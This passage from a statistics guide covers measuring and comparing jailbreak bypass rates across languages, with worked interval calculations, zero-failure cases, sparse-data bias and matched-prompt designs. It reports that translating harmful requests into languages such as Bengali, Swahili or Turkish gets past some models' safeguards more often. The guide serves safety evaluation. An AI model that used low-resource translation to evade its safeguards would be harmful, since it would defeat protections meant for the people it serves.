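| 2% | 500 | 10 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 92.0 | 96.2 | 98.8 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
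| 20% | 500 | 100 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.6 |

The Wald interval's coverage is below the nominal level in every row, though the shortfall is negligible with 500 prompts at a 20% rate. Coverage depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of prompts. The three rows with ten expected failures use 50, 200 and 500 prompts, and their Wald coverage is similar, between 92.6% and 93.8%.

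Wilson coverage falls below 95% in two rows. Failure counts are whole numbers, so coverage jumps whenever the interval for one of those counts starts or stops including the true rate. At a true rate of 2% with 50 prompts, the Wilson interval for three failures starts at 2.06%, narrowly missing the true rate. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

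The same method works for comparing two languages. Suppose the true rate is 2% in both, so the true ratio is 1 and the true difference is zero. With 50 prompts per language, at least one language has no failures in 60% of studies, and the log interval can't be calculated. In the other 40%, the interval contains the true ratio almost every time. With 200 prompts per language, 3.5% of studies have no log interval, and coverage among the rest is 98.9%. Also with 200 prompts, coverage is 95.5% for the score interval and 96.4% for Newcombe's interval.

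Coverage above 95% means that the interval is wider than necessary, so the study is more likely to miss a real gap. Fuyama, Hagiwara and Matsuyama (2021), in *A simulation study of regression approaches for estimating risk ratios*, found the same excess coverage in simulated medical data. It was most noticeable with 2,500 patients, only a fifth of them in the exposed group, and an outcome rate of 1%, or about 25 events. Their intervals came from regression models that adjusted for other patient characteristics, so the agreement is only indirect support.

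### Published tests of these methods

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes the Wald interval's coverage as chaotic and warns that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe are unreliable. For small samples, it recommends the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

Bowyer and colleagues applied the argument to language model testing. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their intended coverage at all four sizes. On small tests, normal-approximation intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true difference less often than intended.

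Averaging coverage over all possible rates understates the problem for jailbreak research, where the rates of interest are often near zero. For a true rate of 2% and 100 prompts, an exact calculation shows that the 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only 86.6% of the time.

Arawjo tested more methods on simulated pass rates from 2% to 98%, with samples of up to 100 items. Wald coverage averaged 82.6%, with a minimum of 17%. Wilson coverage averaged 95.3%, with a minimum of 90.8%, and Clopper-Pearson coverage averaged 97.6%, with a minimum of 95.0%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did as badly as the Wald interval, at 82.5%. If a sample has no failures, its resamples can't have any. Anglin also found the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate methods in simulations with 10 to 250 texts.

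The evidence about ratios is less direct. *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 intervals for the ratio of two independent proportions. The best was an approximation to the score method that adds 0.5 to the observed counts. Miettinen and Nurminen's intervals had 95.1% coverage in a simulation study from drug epidemiology, *Obtaining Valid Compatibility Intervals for Sequence Symmetry Analyses Utilizing Active Comparators*, though for a different kind of ratio.

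Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well enough when a test is large, but they argue that there is little reason to risk it, because the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. They also decline to name a sample size above which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the context. The coverage table supports this, since 500 prompts are plenty at a rate of 20% but not at 2%.

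They recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models. It starts from a prior, a description of which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the observed counts. Their prior is uniform, so it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The method gives a range for the gap and a probability that one rate is higher than the other. For GPT-4o, the probability that the Bengali rate is higher than the English rate is about 95% on HarmBench and about 89% on AdvBench.

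A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one failure and one safe response to each language. With 16 failures in one language and 8 in the other, this changes the estimates little. With 4 and 1, the ratio of the average estimated rates drops from 4 to 2.5, so the prior matters nearly as much as the data. This prior also had an advantage in the main simulations, which drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution. Bowyer and colleagues tested other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the normal approximation's.

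Arawjo accepts the case against the normal approximation but criticizes one proposed replacement, the Bayesian method for two models tested on the same questions. In Arawjo's simulations, this method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. The criticism doesn't apply to the Wilson interval, which both papers recommend for a single rate.

### Which interval to use

For a single bypass rate, the Wilson interval is a good default. Clopper-Pearson is better when a developer needs a guarantee, such as to support a claim that the rate is below some limit, because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level if the responses are independent.

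Newcombe's method suits the difference between two independent rates. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of how much training text language models can reproduce, uses it for differences between groups. The study also uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for single rates and a paired version of Newcombe's method when two models are tested on the same items.

The score method is the safer choice for a ratio. The log method is easier to check by hand, and the two almost agree when the languages have 16 and 8 failures. With 4 and 1 failures, however, the log method gives an upper limit of 36 and the score method gives 27. The log method can't be used if either language has zero failures.

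### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two languages by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, and conclude that the rates are equal if they do. Arawjo lists this as a common practice and writes that it "does not answer the question" of which condition is best.

Suppose a model fails on 8 of 200 prompts in English and 20 of 200 in Swahili. The Wilson intervals for the two rates, 2.0% to 7.7% and 6.6% to 14.9%, overlap, but the data still show a higher rate in Swahili. Newcombe's interval for the difference is 1.0 to 11.3 percentage points, which excludes zero, and the log interval for the ratio is 1.1 to 5.5, which excludes 1.

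If each language's bypass rate has a margin of error of h points, the two intervals overlap whenever the gap between the rates is smaller than 2h. The margin on the difference is only about 1.4h because the two errors are independent and partly cancel, which is also why Newcombe's method combines distances as squares. A gap between 1.4h and 2h therefore produces overlapping intervals even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. Calculating an interval for the gap itself avoids this problem.

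### Gaps that are not statistically significant

A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes equality (a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1). By that standard, neither of GPT-4o's Bengali gaps is significant. This does not show that the model is equally safe in Bengali and English, because the HarmBench interval includes a ratio of 4 as well as 1, and the observed ratio of 2 fits the data better than either.

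Even identical counts don't show that two rates are equal. GPT-4o failed on 8 of the 200 HarmBench requests in Telugu, a low-resource language, the same number as in English. The observed ratio is 1, but its log interval runs from 0.38 to 2.6, so the true Telugu rate could be double the English rate. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to 4.2 percentage points.

To show that a gap is small, a study needs an interval that lies entirely within a range the reader considers negligible. In the AdvBench comparison, the interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 1.8 points, which excludes an increase of more than about two harmful answers per 100 requests. For a reader who would tolerate an increase of that size, this is reasonable evidence that the gap on these prompts is small. But the comparison gives very little evidence about whether the safeguards are several times weaker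 in Bengali, because the ratio could still be above 20.

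## When there are few failures or none

Strict judging makes small failure counts common. For attacks in low-resource languages on three open-weight models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a mean bypass rate of 2.7% under a strict evaluator. At a true rate of 2.7%, 75 prompts would produce about two failures on average, and about 13% of such tests would produce none. If English has no failures and the other language has at least one, the ratio of the other language's observed bypass rate to the English rate is infinite.

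In Gaikwad's test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the model failed on none of the 75 prompts in English and on eight in Swahili.

### What zero failures rule out

If a model's true bypass rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. A researcher can look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5% and treat anything higher as implausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

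The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The solution is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 75 prompts it gives 4% (the exact solution is 3.9%), so Llama's lack of failures in English is compatible with a failure rate of one request in 25. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 4.8%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

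*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) explained the rule to surgeons, who were publishing series of keyhole operations with no major injuries to blood vessels. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. Larger prompt sets also lower the upper limit. Olmo 3.1 had no failures on HarmBench's 200 English requests, so the upper limit on its English failure rate is 1.5%. Its average failure rate on the translations was 13.7%, nine times that limit, which leaves little doubt that there is a large gap between English and the translations, whatever its cause.

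The limit is not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make them look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that a cautious limit can also have the opposite effect when it is used in another calculation. If a researcher uses 4% as Llama's English rate, the Swahili rate of 10.7% is only 2.7 times as high, so a pessimistic assumption about English makes the language gap look smaller.

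Bayesian methods give an estimate above zero even when there are no failures, but the result depends on the prior, including among priors meant to be neutral. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit for 0 of 75 is 3.9% and the average estimate is 1.3%. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers these to 2.5% and 0.7%. Winkler and colleagues argue that neither prior is realistic for a rare event, because each puts half its probability on rates above 50%.

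### A ratio with zero in the denominator

The log interval for a ratio cannot be computed when English has no failures, because its standard error includes one divided by the number of English failures. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the failures and 0.5 to the safe responses in each language. For Swahili and English, the ratio becomes (8.5/76) / (0.5/76) = 17, with a log interval of 1.0 to 289.

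The ratio of 17 comes largely from the choice to add 0.5. When both languages have the same number of prompts, adding a constant c gives a ratio of (8 + c)/c, which is 9 if c is 1 and 81 if c is 0.1. When the groups are unequal, the researcher can also add a different constant to each. Gaikwad's pooled figures, 35 of 375 against 0 of 75, give a ratio of 14 with the standard correction. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* describes another widely used correction, which adds a larger constant to the larger group and gives a ratio of 43 for the same data.

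The score interval needs no added constant. When the English count is zero, even a very high ratio is consistent with the data, so the interval has a lower limit but no upper one. The table shows the results of these methods for each language separately. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. With the total number of failures held fixed, each p-value is the probability that chance alone would place so few of them in English.

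| Language compared with English | Failures out of 75 | Ratio after adding 0.5 (log interval) | Score interval for the ratio | Difference in points (Newcombe interval) | One-sided Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Bengali | 8 | 17 (1.0 to 289) | 2.2 to infinity | 10.7 (3.6 to 19.7) | 0.003 |
| Hindi, Yoruba | 7 | 15 (0.87 to 258) | 1.9 to infinity | 9.3 (2.5 to 18.0) | 0.007 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 11 (0.62 to 195) | 1.3 to infinity | 6.7 (0.5 to 14.7) | 0.029 |

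The difference is more informative here because its interval has two finite limits and doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant. If a reader needs a ratio, its lower limit is the useful part. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, recommend inverting the ratio so that the group with no events is in the numerator. The estimated ratio of the English rate to the Swahili rate is then 0, with an upper limit of 0.46, so the English rate is probably less than half the Swahili rate.

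Möller and Ahrenfeldt also found that the choice of method matters most in small samples. They compared five ways to calculate an interval for the odds ratio in invented trials where one group had no events and the other had a 10% event rate. The upper limit ranged from 1.9 to 5.3 with 20 patients per group, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 with 200 per group. They advise researchers to report an interval even when one group has no events, because calling the ratio impossible to estimate understates the evidence.

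### Why pooling five languages overstates the evidence

English accounted for one-sixth of the 450 responses behind Gaikwad's pooled result. If language made no difference, each of the 35 failures would have about a five-in-six chance of being in another language, and the chance that all 35 would be is roughly (5/6)^35, or 0.0017. Fisher's test gives the exact figure, 0.0013.

However, the languages share the same 75 requests, and a request that gets past the safeguards in Hindi may well do so in Bengali. If the same few requests get past them in every language, the evidence is closer to that from a single language, with at most 8 failures against 0 in English. Fisher's test then gives p = 0.003. This is still fairly strong evidence that the model fails more often outside English, but weaker than the pooled result. A full analysis would also account for the English responses coming from these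 same 75 requests.

The published counts show that between 10 and 35 different requests failed in at least one language, depending on how much the failures overlap. The minimum is 10 because Bengali had four failures on the 50 standard prompts and Swahili had six on the 25 prompts that came with a context passage.

The 25 contextual prompts account for 24 of the 35 failures. Fisher's test gives p = 0.008 for these prompts alone (24 of 125 responses against 0 of 25) and p = 0.13 for the standard prompts (11 of 250 against 0 of 50), though both tests still assume independent responses. The evidence for a language gap in this model therefore comes mostly from the 25 contextual prompts.

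### How sparse data inflate a ratio

Even when every language has some failures, estimated ratios tend to be too far from 1 if some combination of language and outcome has few cases. Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016) explain why in *Sparse data bias*.

The estimated ratio is biased upward because chance errors in its denominator raise it more than they lower it. Suppose a model is expected to produce 12 failures in Swahili and 3 in English, a true ratio of 4. If English produces 5 failures instead, the ratio falls to 2.4, and if it produces 1, the ratio rises to 12. The average of 2.4, 4 and 12 is 6.1, which is above the true ratio. Regression models estimate the logarithm of the ratio, which chance distorts more evenly, but converting the result back to an ordinary ratio adds upward bias again.

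Adjusting for other variables makes the problem worse. A researcher who wants to allow for harm type and attack method when comparing languages would usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios. The estimates depend on the failures within each combination of language, harm type and attack method, and many combinations may have none. The estimated odds ratios can grow as the researcher adds variables, even if the data set is large.

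Greenland and colleagues give an example from a study of intensive care admissions after joint replacement. Before adjustment, the odds of admission were 10.6 times as high for people who had ever smoked as for those who had not. In a regression with 12 explanatory variables and 120 admissions, the odds ratio rose to 65, with a 95% interval of 6.3 to 672. Smoking plausibly raises the odds of admission, but not 65-fold. Adjusting for other risk factors is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so sparse data probably produced much of it.

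Another of their examples is a large ratio based on very little data. A study of childhood leukaemia near a nuclear reprocessing plant compared children whose fathers had received at least 100 millisieverts of radiation with those whose fathers had received less. Three of the four children in the high-exposure group had leukaemia, compared with one of the 20 others. The odds ratio is (3 × 19) / (1 × 1) = 57. Moving one child with leukaemia from the high-exposure group to the other group reduces it to 19. A researcher can check a language gap the same way, by changing one verdict in the language with fewer failures and recalculating.

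The bias can remain even when the counts are fairly large. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from an artificial population in which half had a disease. The true odds ratio was 9.3, but the estimates averaged 11.2. Each sample had about 50 cases, far more than the number of failures in most jailbreak studies. The average excludes any sample with an empty cell, where the estimate could have been infinite.

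### Penalised estimates

An ordinary regression finds the odds ratio that makes the observed data most probable. With 8 failures in Swahili and none in English, that ratio is infinite. A penalised regression adds a penalty for extreme values, which pulls the estimate towards 1.

Firth's method uses a penalty that depends only on the structure of the data, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which ratios are plausible. For a simple comparison of two groups, it is the same as adding 0.5 to each cell. The odds ratio for Swahili is then (8.5 × 75.5) / (0.5 × 67.5) = 19. In the leukaemia example, Firth's method only reduces the estimate from 57 to 30, which Greenland and colleagues still consider implausible.

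They prefer a penalty based on outside knowledge. The researcher chooses a wide range that almost certainly contains the true odds ratio, called a 95% prior interval, and adds a pair of artificial records that carry the same information. A pair with a weight of 1 each, one showing a failure and the other a safe response, corresponds to a prior interval of 1/39 to 39 and lowers the leukaemia estimate to 11.6. Heavier records correspond to a narrower interval.

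For Swahili and English, the penalty in effect moves some failures from Swahili to English. If each record has weight w and the odds ratio is R, the number it moves is

m = w × (R − 1) / (R + 1)

The fitted model's expected failure counts are then 8 − m in Swahili and m in English, and R must equal the odds ratio of those counts. With w = 1, the solution is m = 0.81, which gives expected counts of 7.19 and 0.81 and R = (7.19/67.81) / (0.81/74.19) = 9.7.

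The next table repeats the calculation for several prior intervals. The 95% intervals for the resulting odds ratio use the profile likelihood method, which Greenland and colleagues recommend for sparse data. Each interval includes every odds ratio whose fit, including the penalty, is close enough to the best one.

| 95% prior interval for the odds ratio | Weight of each record | Estimated odds ratio | 95% interval |
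|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0 | Infinite | 4.0 to infinity |
| 1/648 to 648 | 0.5 | 19 | 2.3 to 2,400 |
| 1/39 to 39 | 1 | 9.7 | 1.8 to 180 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 1.95 | 5.4 | 1.4 to 36 |
| 1/4 to 4 | 4.54 | 2.8 | 1.0 to 9.4 |

All five rows use the same 150 responses. The data support a higher failure rate in Swahili under each of these priors, though only barely under the narrowest one. The estimated size of the difference depends largely on the prior.

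Greenland and colleagues advise choosing an interval wide enough that readers from the field would agree it almost certainly contains the true value. In epidemiology, 1/39 to 39 is usually wide enough. That interval is harder to defend for jailbreaks, where much larger differences occur. GPT-4's odds of failure on AdvBench were more than 100 times as high in Zulu as in English. In another study, Llama 3.1 8B itself failed to refuse 30.5% of unsafe prompts in Turkish and 2.5% in English, an odds ratio of 17. Under a prior of 1/4 to 4, a ratio that large would have been nearly impossible. These results therefore favour one of the wider priors, which leave the upper limit of the Swahili ratio in the hundreds or thousands.

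Like Fisher's test, exact methods calculate probabilities from the possible ways of distributing the failures between the languages, without assuming a bell curve. For 8 failures against 0, the exact 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.8 to infinity. The matching estimate is 12, the odds ratio at which all 8 failures would be in Swahili half the time. Greenland and colleagues caution that exact intervals are often wider than necessary and that the computation becomes impractical with many variables.

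In *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (2023), Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues compared these remedies on simulated data. In one severe case, the model had four variables and each data set had 100 people, with 5% of them in the exposed group and five events expected.

| Method | Average estimate when the true odds ratio is 1 | Average estimate when it is 4 |
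|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Firth | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Exact | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Prior of 1/648 to 648 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Prior of 1/39 to 39 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Firth's method and the exact method removed little of the bias, and Firth's made it worse when there was no real effect. The two priors did better, although the narrower one underestimated a true ratio of 4. These averages cover only simulated data sets for which ordinary regression gave an estimate, which excludes many with empty cells. The groups were also far less balanced than those in a study that sends equal numbers of prompts in two languages, so the bias in such a study should be smaller. Gosho and colleagues recommend trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes.

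### The significance filter

Small studies also exaggerate gaps when researchers publish or emphasise only statistically significant results, because a small study can reach significance only if the observed gap is large.

Suppose a researcher tests 50 prompts in each language and uses a two-sided Fisher test at the 5% level. The table shows how many failures there must be in the second language before the gap is significant.

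| Failures in English out of 50 | Failures needed in the other language | Smallest ratio that is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Infinite |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.7 |

Suppose the true bypass rates are 4% in English and 8% in the other language, as GPT-4o showed for English and Bengali on HarmBench. The expected numbers of failures are 2 and 4. If English has two failures, the gap is statistically significant only if the other language has at least ten. A significant result would then show a fivefold or larger gap when the true gap is twofold.

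With these rates, only about 4% of such studies would find a significant gap. Those that did would show an average gap of about 14 percentage points, although the true gap is 4. About two-thirds of them would also have no failures in English. Selecting significant results from studies this small tends to favor that pattern, which also makes a gap look especially convincing.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which significant results overestimate an effect. In this example it is about 3.6. They show that the ratio depends on a study's power, the probability that the study detects a gap of a given size if it exists. With 80% power, significant results overestimate the effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and when it is below about 10%, a significant result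 also has a substantial chance of showing a gap in the wrong direction.

One of their examples is a study of almost 3,000 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. So a few thousand people can be a small sample if the effect is small enough.

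Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that for estimates that follow a bell curve, the relative exaggeration in significant results always grows as power falls. They also proved that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. So if a gap is reported because it was significant, adding an interval doesn't correct the bias. In medicine, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a significant result from a trial with median power overestimates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

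Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating the exaggeration ratio both before and after a study. The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the observed gap may itself be exaggerated. For a language gap, that could be the gap in a larger test of a similar model. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method to use in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 recommendation. The arithmetic in the 50-prompt example is correct either way, but it applies to a particular published gap only if the assumed rates of 4% and 8% are realistic for that model.

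## Using the same prompts and repeated responses

The intervals so far assume separate prompts for each language, but most studies use the same prompts in every language. These matched prompts usually give a more precise comparison because requests differ greatly in how easily they get past a model's safeguards. For example, Atil and colleagues found that models usually resisted requests for harassment but not requests about cybercrime or misinformation. If English and Bengali had separate prompt sets, one set might by chance contain more requests that easily get past safeguards, which would look like a difference between the languages. With matched prompts, those requests appear in both languages, and their effect largely cancels when researchers subtract one rate from the other.

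Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the usual source of this advice for language model evaluations. Miller compares two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two languages. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that a given prompt produces a failure in each language. With n prompts,

variance of the gap with matched prompts = variance with separate prompts − 2 × Cov(x₁, x₂) / n

The covariance is positive when prompts that are risky in one language tend to be risky in the other. GPT-4 showed this pattern on AdvBench, where a request that got through in one language was more likely to get through in another. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores cuts the variance by a third.

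### The table of matched outcomes

GPT-4o failed on 16 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests in Bengali and 8 in English. Matching sorts the requests into four groups:

| | Failed in English | Safe in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in Bengali | k | B | 16 |
| Safe in Bengali | E | the rest | 184 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Evidence about which language is riskier comes only from the discordant prompts, which are the B requests that failed only in Bengali and the E requests that failed only in English. The other requests had the same result in both languages.

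McNemar's exact test treats each discordant prompt as a coin toss. If the two languages are equally risky, a discordant prompt is as likely to have failed in Bengali as in English. When E is the smaller count, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of E or fewer heads in B + E tosses:

p = 2 × [C(B+E, 0) + C(B+E, 1) + … + C(B+E, E)] / 2^(B+E)

Here C(B+E, j) is the number of ways to get exactly j heads.

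If all eight prompts that failed in English also failed in Bengali, the only discordant prompts are the eight that failed in Bengali alone, and the p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. If no prompt failed in both languages, 16 discordant prompts failed only in Bengali and 8 only in English, and the p-value is 0.15.

The same counts give an interval for the difference. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this standard error for matched questions:

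SE = √(B + E − (B − E)²/n) / n

The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √((B + E) / (16 × 8)), where 16 and 8 are the total failures in each language. The table shows how the results depend on the overlap.

| Failed in both | Bengali only | English only | Exact p | Mid-p | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
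| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 1.3 to 6.7 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.7 to 7.3 | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 0.115 | 0.078 | −0.3 to 8.3 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 0.152 | 0.108 | −0.8 to 8.8 | 0.9 to 4.7 |

The observed difference is 4 points and the observed ratio is 2 in every row. Atil and colleagues published only the totals, so readers cannot tell which row is correct. The GPT-4 results suggest at least some overlap, which makes the last row unlikely, but they come from a different model and prompt set. A file with 200 rows and a yes-or-no verdict for each language would show which row is correct, and researchers could release it without any harmful text.

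With complete overlap, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for separate prompt sets, which would need about 580 prompts per language to be as precise. With no overlap, the matched interval is slightly wider than the unmatched one, because chance would produce an overlap of 0.6 requests on average. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, matched standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as unmatched ones. This range shows how much the benefit of matching can vary, but not how large it would be for a language gap, because the figures compare models before and after fine-tuning on 100 questions.

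The formula for the difference relies on a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with so few discordant prompts. Newcombe's method has a matched version that adds the correlation φ between the two languages' verdicts:

lower = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p₂) + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − p₁)(p₂ − l₂) + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The interval is 1.3 to 7.5 points with complete overlap (φ = 0.69) and −0.9 to 9.1 points with no overlap (φ = −0.06).

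### Exact or mid-p

When four requests fail in both languages, the exact p-value is 0.077 but the interval for the difference excludes zero. The two results disagree partly because the exact test is overly cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test wrongly find a difference at the 5% level, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 matched pairs and equal true rates. The exact test did so 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%.

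The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, so its two-sided p-value is lower than the exact test's by that probability. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The large-sample version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and advise against reporting the exact test.

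The exact test is still useful because only it guarantees an error rate of at most 5% in every scenario. For GPT-4o, the exact test is significant if at least six requests failed in both languages, while the mid-p test is significant if at least four did. A researcher should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

### Identical prompts in twelve languages

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tested two small open models on the same items in English and 11 other languages, with one response per item. It compared each language with English using a paired bootstrap, which resamples the shared prompts and keeps each prompt's English and translated results together.

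On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak test set, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 6 in English and 13 in Chinese. This difference was significant at the 5% level in the paired bootstrap. Newcombe's interval for the difference, treating the prompt sets as separate, would run from −1.3 to 15.6 points, which includes zero. Llama refused significantly less often than in English in nine of the 11 languages. The largest drop was in Turkish, from 94% in English to 74%.

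Matching requires a usable prompt in both languages. The study left out any item whose translation stayed in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of six languages, dropped one harmful prompt from all six because the translation model refused to translate it into Hindi, which left 199. Matching also assumes that translation doesn't change the request.

### How often refusals change

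A model can also give different answers to the same prompt in the same language. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts.

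Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. With only two categories, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as a failure, and to 11.4% if it didn't. The share also depended on the type of request. Llama's label was unstable for 89% of the copyright requests but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. HarmBench's standard set has no copyright requests, so refusals may change less often there.

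Some label changes come from the judge. Larsen found 643 prompts to which Llama gave exactly the same response five times at temperature 0, and 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge labelled the identical responses inconsistently for 1 of the Llama prompts and 9 of the Qwen prompts.

For Llama, a single response matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time, and Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts. This is a problem when judging whether a particular request is safe. But it doesn't bias the average bypass rate, because each prompt's chance of being counted as a bypass equals its true bypass rate. Repeating prompts makes the average more precise, but with diminishing returns.

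### What ten responses per prompt are worth

Suppose prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of producing a failure on each attempt. Let μ be the average of these probabilities and v their variance. The variance of a single response to a randomly chosen prompt has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = v + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is variation between prompts, and the second is variation between responses to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. Let r be the between-prompt share, v / (μ(1 − μ)). With m responses to each of n prompts, only the second part shrinks as m grows, and the variance of the measured bypass rate is

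μ(1 − μ) / (nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

Repeating a prompt adds no information if r is 1, because every prompt then either always fails or never fails. If r is 0, all prompts are equally risky and a repeated response is as informative as a response to a new prompt. With 50 prompts, ten responses each and r = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 500 responses give about as much information as 68 independent ones. The next table shows the equivalent number of independent responses for 50 prompts.

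| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.7 | Worth if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 107 | 63 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 179 | 68 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 71 | 50 |

Repeating the same prompts more times cannot raise the effective sample size above n/r, which is 71 when r is 0.7. Testing 500 different prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 500. If 25 of 500 responses to the repeated prompts were failures, the Wilson interval would run from 3.4% to 7.3% if the responses were treated as independent, but from 1.8% to 13.0% using their effective sample size of 68.

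An r of 0.7 is realistic for small open models. Larsen's figures for Llama imply a value between 0.6 and 0.7 at temperature 1, and above 0.9 at temperature 0. This rough estimate uses all three labels and assumes that when a prompt's five responses didn't all get the same label, they split four to one or three to two.

All of this concerns the average over responses, not the chance of at least one failure in several attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that this chance reached 50% under a strict judge after 100 responses to each unchanged request.

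### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between responses, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses or answers. A prompt with a 60% chance of failure at the normal temperature would then always fail at temperature 0, while one with a 40% chance would never fail. This turns some of the variation between responses into variation between prompts, which collecting more responses to each prompt cannot reduce.

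Lowering the temperature can also change the bypass rate. If every prompt has a 5% chance of bypassing the model's safeguards at the normal temperature, the bypass rate at temperature 0 could be zero. Low-temperature results, such as those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, therefore don't show how often the safeguards would fail at the settings people normally use.

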